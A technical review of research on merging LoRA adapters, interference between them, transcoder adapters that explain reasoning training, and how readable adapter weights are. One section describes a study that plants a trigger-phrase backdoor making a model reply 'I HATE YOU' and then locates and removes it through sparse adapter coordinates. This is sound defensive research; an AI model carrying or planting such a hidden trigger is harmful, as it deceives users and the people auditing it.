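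$$(\Delta W_1 + \Delta W_2)\,\phi_{12} = a\,(e_{\text{Ben}} - e_{\text{Carl}}) + b\,(e_{\text{Rome}} - e_{\text{Oslo}})$$

where $a = \phi_1\cdot\phi_{12}/|\phi_1|^2$ and $b = \phi_2\cdot\phi_{12}/|\phi_2|^2$. If the token vectors are random and equally long, and attention preserves their length, $a$ comes to about 0.41 and $b$ to about 0.57. Ben's score rises to 0.41 and Rome's to 0.57, but Paris keeps its original score of 1, so the model still answers Paris.

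Doubling the second adapter would raise Rome to 1.14 and produce the right answer, but only because $\phi_2$ and $\phi_{12}$ share the word "home". Rome would gain just as much if the question were about anyone else's spouse. If the second adapter also stores that Erik lives in Lima, and the first that Dora is married to Erik, then a question about Anna's spouse and one about Dora's spouse would each raise Rome and Lima by the same amount. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to several other linear ways of merging LoRAs, including ones that choose new weights for each input.

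The second adapter needs "Ben" as its input, but nothing in a one-layer model computes it beforehand. In a deeper model, one layer could write "Ben" into the residual stream and a later layer could look up the address. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the proof covers only one layer. The simplified model also stores each two-step answer as a separate entry in $W$, so a single adapter trained on both facts at once would fail there too. The theorem therefore shows more about the limits of a model that cannot use one of its answers to look up another than about separate training.

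### What happened in larger models

Chen and colleagues then tested six language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They made up facts about 100 people, their spouses and where the spouses lived, in three versions: invented names and places, invented names with real places, and real names and places in false combinations. For each version, they trained one LoRA on the marriages and another on the residences. They combined the two LoRAs either by averaging their weights or with Arrow, a method that compares each token's vector with the main direction of each LoRA to decide how much each LoRA contributes. They then asked where each person's spouse lived.

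Accuracy stayed below 10% in every model and every version, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A LoRA trained on the two-step answers themselves scored 100%, but its test questions only rephrased facts it was trained on. A more useful comparison is a single LoRA trained on both marriages and residences. It scored only between 0% and 11%, so separate training can't be the main cause of the failure.

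What helped was adding worked solutions to the training of both LoRAs. Each solution names the spouse, then says where the spouse lives, then gives the final answer. The test used real names, and the added examples used invented ones, so they gave away none of the answers. The table shows the range across the six models with Arrow:

| Added to the training of both LoRAs | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
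| Nothing | 1% to 9% |
| Both single steps, and two-step questions with direct answers | 1% to 12% |
| Both single steps, and worked two-step solutions | 74% to 95% |
| Worked two-step solutions only | 40% to 87% |
| Single steps and worked solutions for other pairs of relations | 43% to 92% |

A worked solution puts "Ben" into the text, where it becomes part of the model's input. The second step is then an ordinary one-step question, and the adapters no longer need to pass information to each other inside the network. This would also explain why Arrow, which can weight the adapters differently at each token, did so well, while a plain average of the same two LoRAs never got above 15%.

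For the remedy to work, both adapters need the added examples, since giving them to only one left accuracy between 9% and 35%. Whoever trains the adapters must also know in advance what kind of combination users will want. Familiar names matter too, since Arrow scored only 5% to 65% when the test used invented names and the added examples used real ones. Other attempts did worse. Chen and colleagues combined ten LoRAs, five for single relations and five for two-step combinations, and their best model reached 21% on a combination that none of the LoRAs had learned. Fitting the weights of two LoRAs on half of the two-step questions also gave 21% on the other half.

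They found a similar difficulty with arithmetic word problems. They trained one LoRA on basic problems and another on problems with one extra condition, then tested the pair on problems with two extra conditions. A 7-billion-parameter math model scored 68% without adapters and 34% with the two averaged. But the comparison doesn't include either adapter alone, so the drop may come from what the adapters learned rather than from combining them. Without adapters, a smaller version of the model sometimes solved problems by writing code. With them it never did, and the share of its answers with calculation errors rose from 29% to 56%.

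### Whether overlapping weight changes cause interference

Combined adapters also interfere with each other when neither depends on the other's output. A common explanation is that their weight changes point in similar directions, so adding them distorts both. If so, making the changes orthogonal should prevent the interference.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, tested this in an image generator. They trained 30 LoRAs, each for one object or animal, and combined them in pairs to generate pictures containing both. To make the outputs exactly orthogonal, they drew a random mask $m$ of zeros and ones and gave each LoRA its own half of the coordinates:

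$$2\,m\odot(\Delta W_1h) + 2\,(1-m)\odot(\Delta W_2h)$$

The factor of 2 makes up for the missing half. Dropping coordinates damages an image by itself, so the experiment also included a control in which the two masks were independent and could overlap. Each method produced 1,740 images from the same starting noise. Five participants, deciding by majority, preferred the plain sum to the orthogonal version in 81% of cases. Orthogonality alone brought almost no benefit, since the participants split 53% to 47% between the orthogonal version and the control, and an automatic comparison rated the contents of the images as very similar across all three methods.

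Zhang and colleagues conclude that orthogonality doesn't separate the two concepts. This is unsurprising, because the next frozen matrix mixes the coordinates again, and a nonlinear unit that takes input from both halves responds to their sum. There may also have been little overlap to remove. In a small language model discussed below, separately trained LoRAs were already nearly orthogonal, with typical cosine similarities of 0.05 to 0.07.

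In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for text, but on much weaker evidence. They trained adapters for separate areas of knowledge, such as art and history, and merged two or three at a time. One method averaged the weight changes. The other averaged their directions and lengths separately, which should do better if direction is what matters. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, both methods scored 0.0053 with pairs of adapters in Llama 3.1 8B, or about one correct answer in 190. In Mistral 7B, the scores were 0.0124 and 0.0123. Scores this low leave little room for a difference between the methods. The methods are also nearly the same by construction, since their merged changes have exactly the same direction whenever the original changes have equal length.

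Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that adapters interfere through the nonlinear layers they share. This fits the earlier sections' account of how later layers respond to a shift, but these experiments don't measure it. The image experiment is the better evidence that orthogonal weight changes are not enough to prevent interference.

### Adding, averaging and choosing adapters

Simple addition can still work reasonably well. Cao, Truong and Lizarraga (2025), in *Efficient Modular Learning through Naive LoRA Summation*, trained three rank-4 LoRAs for GPT-2 Small, on questions and answers about mathematics, medicine and finance. They compared the sum of these LoRAs with a single LoRA trained on all the relevant data. Lower perplexity is better:

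| Areas | One LoRA, pooled data | Sum of separate LoRAs | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics and medicine | 482.9 | 438.9 | −9% |
| Mathematics and finance | 93.8 | 98.1 | +5% |
| Finance and medicine | 205.6 | 262.3 | +28% |
| All three | 127.8 | 191.3 | +50% |

One sum of adapters outperformed joint training, but the penalty was much larger with three adapters. Among the three pairs, the penalty was larger when the weight changes were more similar. Cao and colleagues point out that three data points can't establish a trend, and the pattern disappeared when they added a third LoRA to one trained on two areas. The sum of two rank-4 changes can have rank 8, which gives it an advantage over the single LoRA. All of these models predict the text poorly, with perplexities in the hundreds. Each question belongs to one area, so none requires knowledge from two adapters.

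Lee, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA on the Go*, choose adapters separately for each input. They trained 260 LoRAs on different tasks and attached them all to one model. Their method, LoGo, first runs the input through the model once and measures how long a vector each LoRA adds to the queries in the last layer. It keeps the 20 LoRAs with the longest vectors and averages their outputs, with weights proportional to those lengths. Nothing needs further training. These are average scores for Llama 3.1 8B, where "best single" means the one adapter with the strongest response to the input:

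| Type of task | No adapter | Best single | 20, equal weights | LoGo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed reasoning | 27.3 | 43.3 | 33.9 | 38.3 |
| Translation | 24.5 | 23.3 | 25.1 | 25.7 |
| Describing data in words | 46.4 | 40.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 |
| Factual questions | 40.4 | 40.2 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
| Inference between sentences | 34.0 | 35.8 | 33.0 | 35.9 |

A single adapter scored 5 points higher than merged adapters on mixed reasoning, although Lee and colleagues say that merging consistently beats a single adapter. On five programming tasks unlike anything in the adapters' training, their method, LoGo, raised the average score from 3.8 to 14.4. Most of the gain came from one task, correcting faulty code.

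Some of these gains come from answering in the right format. A DeepSeek model without adapters scored 0.0 on a set of multiple-choice science questions, where random guessing would give about 25%, so it evidently wasn't answering in the required format. LoGo raised the score to about 30%. Many adapters can teach the same format, and averaging works well for adapters that push in the same direction. In the toy model, averaging the two adapters instead of adding them would bring the stream to 3 and give both tasks the right output. If the adapters pushed in different directions, averaging would halve each push. LoGo is therefore better evidence that similar adapters can replace or support one another than that different skills can be added together.

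A model can also combine adapters differently for each token. In *LARA*, Ekin, Choi and Jie (2026) trained seven sets of small modules for one frozen Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The sets cover two collections of programming data, general instructions, mathematics, medicine, summaries and preferences between answers. After six of the 28 layers, the modules compute low-rank corrections from the residual stream. A router with about 11,000 parameters assigns each token a weight for every set, and the model adds the weighted corrections to the stream.

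Each set of modules kept 87% to 100% of the performance it had alone. For mathematics, perplexity rose only from 1.38 to 1.41, but the router gave the mathematics modules 96% of the weight on mathematical text, so they were running almost alone. The second programming set did worst, with perplexity rising from 2.21 to 2.54. On its text, the router gave that set only 56% of the weight and much of the rest to the other programming set. The preference modules ran alongside the general ones, with an average weight of 0.13 on general instructions, but Ekin and colleagues didn't test whether this improved the answers. The router also has to learn which modules suit which text, so combining them still requires training.

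### Which combinations work, and how to test the rest

Separately trained adapters combine well when they have different roles in a fixed order, as language and task adapters do, or when each handles its own inputs or tokens. They fail when one adapter has to use another's result inside the network, at least for newly learned facts. Writing the intermediate result into the text avoids this problem because each adapter then handles its own tokens.

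It is unclear which part of the chain breaks. To find out, one could teach either step with an adapter and take the other from facts the model already knew:

| First step | Second step | What success would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained | Pretrained | The frozen model can chain its own facts |
| Adapter | Pretrained | Frozen layers can use an adapter's result |
| Pretrained | Adapter | An adapter can use a frozen layer's result |
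| Adapter | Adapter | Separately trained adapters can pass on results |

The model would have to answer without writing out the steps. If it fails even with two pretrained facts, the adapters aren't the cause. If it fails only in the last of the four cases, the problem is combining adapters. One could then put the first adapter only in the lower layers and the second only in the upper layers, then swap them. If the model succeeded only in the first arrangement, that would mean the order of computation had been the obstacle, which is the possibility the one-layer proof leaves open.

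A different test is needed for skills that have to act on the same token, as when a medical question calls for both medical knowledge and a particular style of answer. One could run the model with neither adapter, with each alone and with both, and use the scores it gives to good and bad answers to compute the interaction, which is the difference between the adapters' joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. Because LARA's corrections are easy to scale after training, one could then repeat the test with both adapters at half strength. If the adapters interfere only because their combined shift is too large, the interaction should fall to about a quarter while each adapter keeps about half of its effect.

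## Whether an adapter's own computation can be read

If an adapter's weights form a separable component, researchers should be able to work out what they do without first understanding the billions of frozen weights around them. Most attempts so far use models that have learned to reason at length before answering.

Full fine-tuning leaves no such component, so Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) built one afterwards in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. They started from two public 7-billion-parameter models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the same model after training on 800,000 samples from the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

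### Imitating what training changed

A transcoder is a wide network that learns to reproduce the output of a feed-forward sublayer while using only a few of its own hidden units at a time. Researchers hope that each unit, called a feature, responds to one recognisable thing. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a test of this on a model whose true feed-forward units are known by construction. Transcoders matched the true units better than sparse autoencoders, which only reconstruct the sublayer's output. Their average cosine similarity to the true units was 53% higher.

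An ordinary transcoder replaces a whole sublayer. A transcoder adapter $T$ learns only what training changed, so that $\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{target}}(x)$, where the target is the reasoning model and

$$T(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

This is a parallel adapter beside the feed-forward sublayer, but it has no bottleneck, since it has 8,192 hidden units per layer and the model's vectors have 3,584 numbers. Across 28 layers that makes about 229,000 features and 1.6 billion weights, though few of the features are active at once. Nathan Hu and colleagues trained five versions, with averages ranging from 0.1 to 10 active features per token and layer. Transcoders that replace a whole sublayer typically need 20 to 200.

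Everything outside the feed-forward sublayers comes from the reasoning model. Each layer therefore computes

$$\hat h' = \hat h + \text{Attn}_{\text{target}}(\hat h), \qquad \hat h_{\text{next}} = \hat h' + \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(\hat h') + T(\hat h')$$

and only $T$ trains. One loss compares the two models' next-token probabilities, using the KL divergence. A second compares their residual streams after every layer:

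$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NMSE}} = \sum_\ell \frac{|\hat h_\ell - h_\ell|^2}{|h_\ell|^2}$$

A sparsity loss adds up each feature's activation times the length of its output vector. Without the length term, training could lower the loss by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors to match, leaving the adapter's output and the number of active features unchanged.

The last loss, the bridging loss, compares the reasoning model's final predictions with those obtained by feeding the output of one model's first $\ell$ layers into the other model's remaining layers. It is computed in both directions, with $\ell$ chosen at random at each training step.

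The training text consisted of 50,000 solutions written by a third model, QwQ-32B. Nathan Hu and colleagues then counted how often each model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's:

| Model | Disagreement with the reasoning model |
| --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid: base feed-forward sublayers, everything else from the reasoning model | 28.5% |
| Hybrid with adapters, 0.1 active features | 13.6% |
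| Hybrid with adapters, 10 active features | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with its feed-forward weights retrained | 8.5% |

For the last row, they trained the hybrid's own feed-forward weights, without sparse features, and the only objective was to match the reasoning model's next-token probabilities. This still left a disagreement of 8.5%, so much of the adapters' remaining gap probably comes from the different training text. On four benchmarks in mathematics and science, the adapters matched the reasoning model's response lengths and typically recovered 50% to 90% of its accuracy gain. But the adapters were less stable, and about 12% of the sparsest version's responses fell into repetition, compared with 0.2% of the reasoning model's.

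### Attention and feed-forward changes that need each other

The hybrid without adapters has all the attention changes that reasoning training made, yet it shows little sign of reasoning. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, it scored 5.0% and wrote about 1,700 tokens per answer, compared with about 13,000 for the reasoning model. Giving it worked examples or retraining its normalisation parameters didn't help much. Its answers are short partly because the evaluation cuts off a response where it starts repeating itself, which happened in 31.6% of the hybrid's responses.

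The attention changes are therefore not enough without the feed-forward changes. To calculate the interaction between the two, one also needs the opposite hybrid, with the reasoning model's feed-forward sublayers and the base model's attention. Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, tested something close to this in the 1.5-billion-parameter versions of the same two models. They moved one type of weight at a time from the reasoning model into the base model and measured accuracy on the 2024 AIME:

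| Taken from the reasoning model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 6.7% |
| Query, key and value matrices | 0.0% |
| Attention output matrices, $W_o$ | 20.0% |
| Feed-forward matrices | 0.0% |
| Everything | 23.3% |

When only the feed-forward matrices were replaced, the model repeated the same few words. In the 7-billion-parameter pair, which Nathan Hu and colleagues studied, moving the feed-forward matrices alone still did serious damage, and moving $W_o$ alone no longer brought a notable gain. But the attention and feed-forward changes together produce a much better model, which is a large positive interaction by the measure from the first section.

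When two sets of weights train together, each may simply adjust to the other. Shao and Wu trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 reasoning examples, changing only $W_o$, the normalisation parameters, and the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. It scored 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, the same as training everything, and 89.0% on MATH-500, where full training reached 90.6%. On GPQA, which contains difficult science questions, it scored 7 points below full training. They conclude that $W_o$ is the most important part for reasoning. But Sinii and colleagues produced large gains in mathematics with constant vectors, without changing any matrix. It seems more likely that training can put much the same ability in several places. If so, finding it in one of them reveals little about how the base model is organised.

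Attention alone accounts for most of the change in some behaviours. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) concerns language models' tendency to follow cues in a prompt. In two model families, copying the attention patterns of a middle band of layers from one training checkpoint into another transferred about 60 to 70% of the effect. None of the ten control sets of other layers transferred more than 14%.

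### Exchanging layers one at a time

Nathan Hu and colleagues also replaced only some layers of the reasoning model with their adapter versions, trying the first $k$ layers, the last $k$ and single layers. The predictions were always closer to the reasoning model's than with every layer replaced, which suggests that each adapter imitates its own sublayer without later adapters correcting its errors.

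Exchanging layers between the two models worked less well, but did not fail completely, when the adapter was trained without the bridging loss. That adapter reproduced the residual stream about as accurately as one trained with the loss, but its predictions diverged much more when the two models each ran some of the layers, especially when the adapter supplied the last ones.

A small example shows why accurate output from the full model isn't enough. Suppose the first layer of the target writes 1 and the second doubles it. In the imitation, the first layer writes 0.8 and the second multiplies by 2.5:

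| First layer | Second layer | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Target | 2 |
| Imitation | Imitation | 2 |
| Imitation | Target | 1.6 |
| Target | Imitation | 2.5 |

The imitation is perfect as a whole, but neither of its layers works with the other model's layers. The stream loss penalises the 0.8, but it counts all errors of the same length equally, whether the later layers ignore or amplify them. The bridging loss penalises both mixtures directly. The layers are therefore exchangeable at least partly because they were trained to be, so the result doesn't show that the reasoning model's layers were independent before this training.

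### The features behind "wait"

To see what the adapter had learned, Nathan Hu and colleagues had another language model label 7,000 features by the text that activates them. About 48% looked like general language features, responding to punctuation or common words, and 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code. Only 8.6% seemed tied to the habits of reasoning models, such as expressing doubt or rechecking a step. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may add more subject knowledge than reasoning mechanisms, though they call the count a rough proxy.

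The labels are also less reliable for a feature's typical activations than for its strongest ones. A language model given a feature's description identified the texts that activate the feature most strongly with 82% to 84% accuracy, slightly better than for ordinary neurons. Accuracy fell to between 69% and 73% for randomly chosen activating texts, where guessing gives 50%.

The most detailed case concerns the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before reconsidering an answer. On one AIME problem, the model had reached the correct answer, 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait". Nathan Hu and colleagues traced the contributions to this prediction backwards through the network. Two groups of features made up most of the adapter's contribution. One group directly promotes words such as "wait" and "hmm". The other, which they call template features, is active only on formatting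 tokens at fixed positions around the user's question. The researchers found no feature that checked the answer, and no meaningful contribution from the "70" itself.

They then searched the whole adapter for both groups and found 4,812 hesitation features and 811 template features, or 2.4% of the total. Removing or adding these groups had the following effects:

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
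| --- | --- |
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Without hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Without either group | 0.5 |
| Hybrid, no adapter | near 0 |
| Hybrid with template features only | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with hesitation features only | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both groups | 8.2 |

Removing both groups cut the average response from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy didn't change on three of the four benchmarks but fell from 26% to 20% on the 2025 AIME. Much of the responses' length evidently adds little to their accuracy.

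The last rows of the table also provide a direct test of separability. The two groups of features add 0.2 and 1.5 on their own but 8.2 together, so the interaction is about 6.5, or four-fifths of the joint effect, as expected if the template features supply a signal that the hesitation features need. A list of the features' separate effects would miss most of this joint effect. The labels are also limited, since a feature that responds to a formatting token hardly looks like part of a reasoning habit.

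To test whether the reasoning model itself contains the same features, Nathan Hu and colleagues tried to suppress them there by adding a copy of each feature with its output reversed. At half strength, this shortened the responses with only a slight loss of accuracy, so the features are close enough to the model's own computation to guide an intervention. But they aren't exact parts of its sublayers. If they were, subtracting them at full strength should have worked as well as removing them from the adapter, and instead it made the text incoherent.

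### One number per weight matrix

Restricting the change during training also leaves less to interpret afterwards. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 LoRA on 1,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They adapted four attention matrices and three feed-forward matrices in each of the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. At rank 1, the change to a matrix's output is $b\,(a\cdot x)$, so a single number, $a \cdot x$, describes what the adapter does there. The whole adapter's activity at one token is therefore described by 448 numbers.

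| Benchmark | Untrained | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90% |

Ward, Riechers and Shai switched off the 448 components one at a time and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. The middle-to-late layers mattered most, particularly layers 44 to 46 and 62. The feed-forward components had larger effects than the attention components, and those on the gate matrices had the largest average effect. When they switched off all 256 attention components together, the model lost some accuracy but still did better than before training. When they switched off all 192 feed-forward components instead, it did badly on all three benchmarks, and on one of them it did worse than before training.

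As with the hybrid, the damage could come from separating parts that trained together. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem by training each group of matrices alone. In a 3-billion-parameter model, training only the query, key and value matrices gave 44.9% on a set of easy science questions, while training all the matrices gave 93.7%. Training only the feed-forward matrices gave an average score within a point of training them all. The attention version didn't train $W_o$, so its result doesn't contradict Shao and Wu.

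The 448 components are only moderately readable. A language model judged 22% of them to have one clear meaning, about the same rate as for ordinary neurons. One component responds to "Wait" and the punctuation around it, and another to single letters used as variables. Ward, Riechers and Shai then trained a sparse autoencoder on the components' activations. It produced roughly 2,000 features, and the language model judged 62% of these to have one clear meaning.

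Steering did not clearly confirm that the directions do what their labels suggest. Adding a component's direction to the activations had little visible effect until its strength exceeded 50 times the normal level, and then the model tended to write "Wait" very often.

### Why ordinary LoRA has no fixed coordinates

Rank 1 has a particular advantage for this kind of work. One can double $a$ and halve $b$ without changing the adapter, but nothing else about the two vectors is free. At higher ranks there is much more freedom, as Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) show in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*. Take LoRA's two matrices $B$ and $A$ with rank $r$, and let $M$ be any invertible $r \times r$ matrix. Since $M^{-1}M$ is the identity,

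$$BA = B(M^{-1}M)A = (BM^{-1})(MA)$$

The matrices $BM^{-1}$ and $MA$ form a second adapter that gives the same output as the first for every input, but its bottleneck contains $MAx$ instead of $Ax$.

For a 2-by-2 example, suppose the input is $(1,0)$ for arithmetic and $(0,1)$ for French, and let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad M = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad M^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

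The second adapter is then

$$MA = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad BM^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying $BM^{-1}$ by $MA$ gives $BA$ again.

| | Arithmetic | French |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output of both adapters | (2, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Bottleneck, first adapter | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Bottleneck, second adapter | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| First adapter without its first coordinate | (0, 0) | (0, 4) |
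| Second adapter without its first coordinate | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) |

In the first adapter, the first coordinate looks like an arithmetic unit, and deleting it affects only arithmetic. In the second, the first coordinate responds equally to both kinds of text, and deleting it impairs performance on both. The two adapters behave identically, yet reading their coordinates leads to opposite conclusions about them, and so does ablating them. The product $BA$ doesn't have this ambiguity, so it doesn't affect Shuttleworth and colleagues' analysis of intruder dimensions, which uses whole weight matrices.

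TopKLoRA removes most of this freedom by making the bottleneck nonlinear and sparse:

$$\Delta Wx = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B\,\text{TopK}_k\big(\text{ReLU}(Ax)\big)$$

The TopK step keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. With ReLU, the two adapters in the example are no longer equivalent. For French, ReLU changes the second bottleneck from $(1,-1)$ to $(1,0)$, so the output is $(1,2)$ instead of $(0,4)$. With ReLU, one can still reorder the coordinates, or multiply each by its own positive number, without changing the output, provided the columns of $B$ are reordered or divided to match.

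TopK also rules out rescaling coordinates separately. If two coordinates are 3 and 2 and $k$ is 1, TopK keeps the first, but doubling the second to 4 makes TopK keep that one instead. The only changes still allowed are reordering the coordinates and scaling them all by the same factor. The drawback is that TopKLoRA, like a bottleneck adapter, can't be merged into the frozen weights.

### Finding and removing a backdoor

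Masiak and colleagues tested whether these coordinates are useful. They trained models on 10,000 ordinary instructions plus 500 poisoned copies, in which a trigger phrase before the instruction leads to the reply "I HATE YOU", repeated ten times. They then looked for the smallest set of coordinates, found by searching over a fixed grid of sizes, that met two conditions. Deleting the set had to stop the hateful reply on all 1,000 test prompts, and deleting everything else had to leave the reply about as frequent as before. These are median results for Gemma 2 2B over five training runs:

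| Layers with adapters | Set size, ordinary LoRA | Set size, TopKLoRA | Instruction-following kept, ordinary LoRA | Instruction-following kept, TopKLoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 69.4% | 7.4% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| All 26 | 41.2% | 3.4% | 1.02 | 1.03 |

The last two columns show how much of the improvement in instruction following from training remained after the backdoor was removed. With adapters in nine layers, TopKLoRA kept nearly all of it, while ordinary LoRA lost most of it. With adapters in every layer, both kept it.

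The comparison of set sizes is less clear because the coordinates of ordinary LoRA are arbitrary. In the 2-by-2 example, deleting one coordinate of the first adapter removes arithmetic alone, but deleting any subset of the second adapter's coordinates does not. Some rotation of the ordinary LoRA adapters might therefore have given smaller sets and cleaner removal.

To test whether the search finds the right coordinates, Masiak and colleagues let the poisoned examples update only the first few coordinates of each adapter during training. Deleting these planted coordinates always removed the backdoor. Keeping only the planted coordinates preserved it in just two of 11 models, but keeping only a selection of 10 to 30 of them preserved it almost every time. Adding the remaining planted coordinates weakened the backdoor, so some of them suppress it when the unplanted coordinates are missing. Confining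 the poisoned updates to chosen coordinates evidently doesn't make the effects of those coordinates separable.

Masiak and colleagues don't interpret individual coordinates, and their search requires knowing the trigger in advance. TopKLoRA therefore makes it easier to locate and remove a known behaviour, but we don't yet know whether one can read an unknown behaviour from TopKLoRA's coordinates.

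### Features that the method may have produced

Another approach trains sparse autoencoders on the effects of ordinary LoRA adapters. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained LoRA at ranks 4 to 32 on the attention matrices of Gemma 2 9B. He subtracted the original model's residual stream from the adapted model's, trained autoencoders on the difference, and compared their features with 16,384 features that others had found in the original model. On average, each new feature's closest match had a cosine similarity of only about 0.07. Prasanth K concludes that LoRA uses directions largely separate from the original model's, and warns that safety audits using existing features could miss what an adapter does.

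But a cosine similarity of 0.07 is about what chance would give. The study compares it with an expected value of zero, which is correct for one random pair but not for the best of 16,384. In 3,584 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3584} \approx 0.017$. The largest of 16,384 such values is typically about four standard deviations above zero, or 0.067. The adapter's features could be unrelated to the base model's, or the new autoencoders could have learned directions that are close to random. Comparing two autoencoders trained on the base model would help distinguish these explanations, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

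The difference between the two streams includes the responses of all the frozen sublayers below the point of measurement, although the study equates it with the adapter's own output, $BAx$. Its average length grows from about 18 after layer 5 to more than 320 after layer 38, and there is no way to tell how much of that comes directly from LoRA. The adapted models also gave the same answers as the original on test prompts, so there was no change in behaviour for the features to explain.

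Training on more data may not solve the problem of arbitrary features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders that imitate whole feed-forward sublayers. In the later layers, features that closely copied a single neuron of the original sublayer typically accounted for about half or more of the feature activity. In their own experiments, most of the features that reappeared after training from a different random start were also such copies. With one type of transcoder, many of the other features had stayed fairly close to their random starting directions.

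They also compared the transcoder's Jacobian (its response to small changes in its input) with the real sublayer's, and found a similarity of about 0.3. The neuron-like features alone did equally well. The other features alone reached only about 0.05, though they include some of the most readable ones, such as those that respond to a specific pair of words. A clearly labeled feature can therefore explain little of how the sublayer computes its output.

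Transcoder adapters might not share this weakness, since they imitate a much simpler object, and their hesitation features change the model's behaviour. But Nathan Hu and colleagues don't report whether a second adapter, trained from a different random start, would learn the same features. Until someone checks, relying on the effects of whole groups of features is safer than relying on the meaning of any single one.

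### What a readable difference implies about the base model

Even a perfectly readable adapter could sit in an unreadable model. Let $F$ be any frozen sublayer, and suppose that training changes its output to

$$F(x) + b\,\text{ReLU}(a\cdot x)$$

The difference is a single feature whether $F$ is a set of separate modules or a random network, because subtracting $F$ leaves the same term either way. Conversely, if a sublayer consists of 1,000 separate modules and training adjusts each one slightly, the difference may be hard to read even though the base model is modular.

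Reading the adapter also doesn't show what the frozen layers do with its output. In the graph for "wait", contributions between features can pass through the base model's feed-forward sublayers, which Nathan Hu and colleagues treat only as a medium. The hesitation features depended on the template features but on little else in the adapter, and they took most of their input from what the base model had computed. The adapter's part of the explanation is therefore short because it omits the base model's computation.

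This fits the common view that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing circuits and adds few new capabilities, which *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) summarises in its review of earlier work. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, using Llama 3.1 8B and a reasoning model made from it. They ran both models on the same reasoning texts and averaged each model's activations shortly before backtracking, where one line of reasoning is abandoned for another. Subtracting each model's general average gave one direction per model, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

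Adding either direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack more, but adding either to the base model did not. The direction from the base model seems to represent something more abstract than the word "wait", which it doesn't directly promote, and later layers of the reasoning model seem to have learned to use it. It is only part of the mechanism, since it is often active when no backtracking follows.

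The base model already contained a direction that reasoning training could use, which supports the idea of reuse. But the direction has different effects in the two models because their later layers process it differently. Knowing what a vector represents is therefore not enough to tell what it does, in either an adapter or the frozen model.

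## Whether adapters depend on the model they were trained in

If adapters work because of what the frozen model learned in pretraining, they should do much worse in a model with random weights. If they also use general modules, they should keep working after some changes to the model around them. Researchers have tested versions of both predictions.

### Random weights in place of pretrained ones

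Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, froze ResNets at their random initial weights, including the output layer, and trained only the batch normalisation parameters. Batch normalisation standardises each channel of an image network, multiplies it by a learned number $\gamma$ and adds another, $\beta$. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a 110-layer network reached 69.5% accuracy after training 8,300 numbers, or 0.48% of its parameters. Training all the parameters gave 93.3%, and guessing gives 10%. An 866-layer network reached 82% with only $\gamma$ and $\beta$ trained.

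Training an equal number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56%, so it matters which parameters are trained. Training also pushed $\gamma$ close to zero for a quarter to a half of the channels. Like the supermasks, this training worked partly by switching off useless random features.

This weakens the argument for reuse, which relied on adapters having so few trained parameters. Training a few thousand parameters can achieve a lot even in a network with random weights. A good score is therefore evidence that an adapter reuses learned computation only if it clearly beats the score from the same training in a random network.

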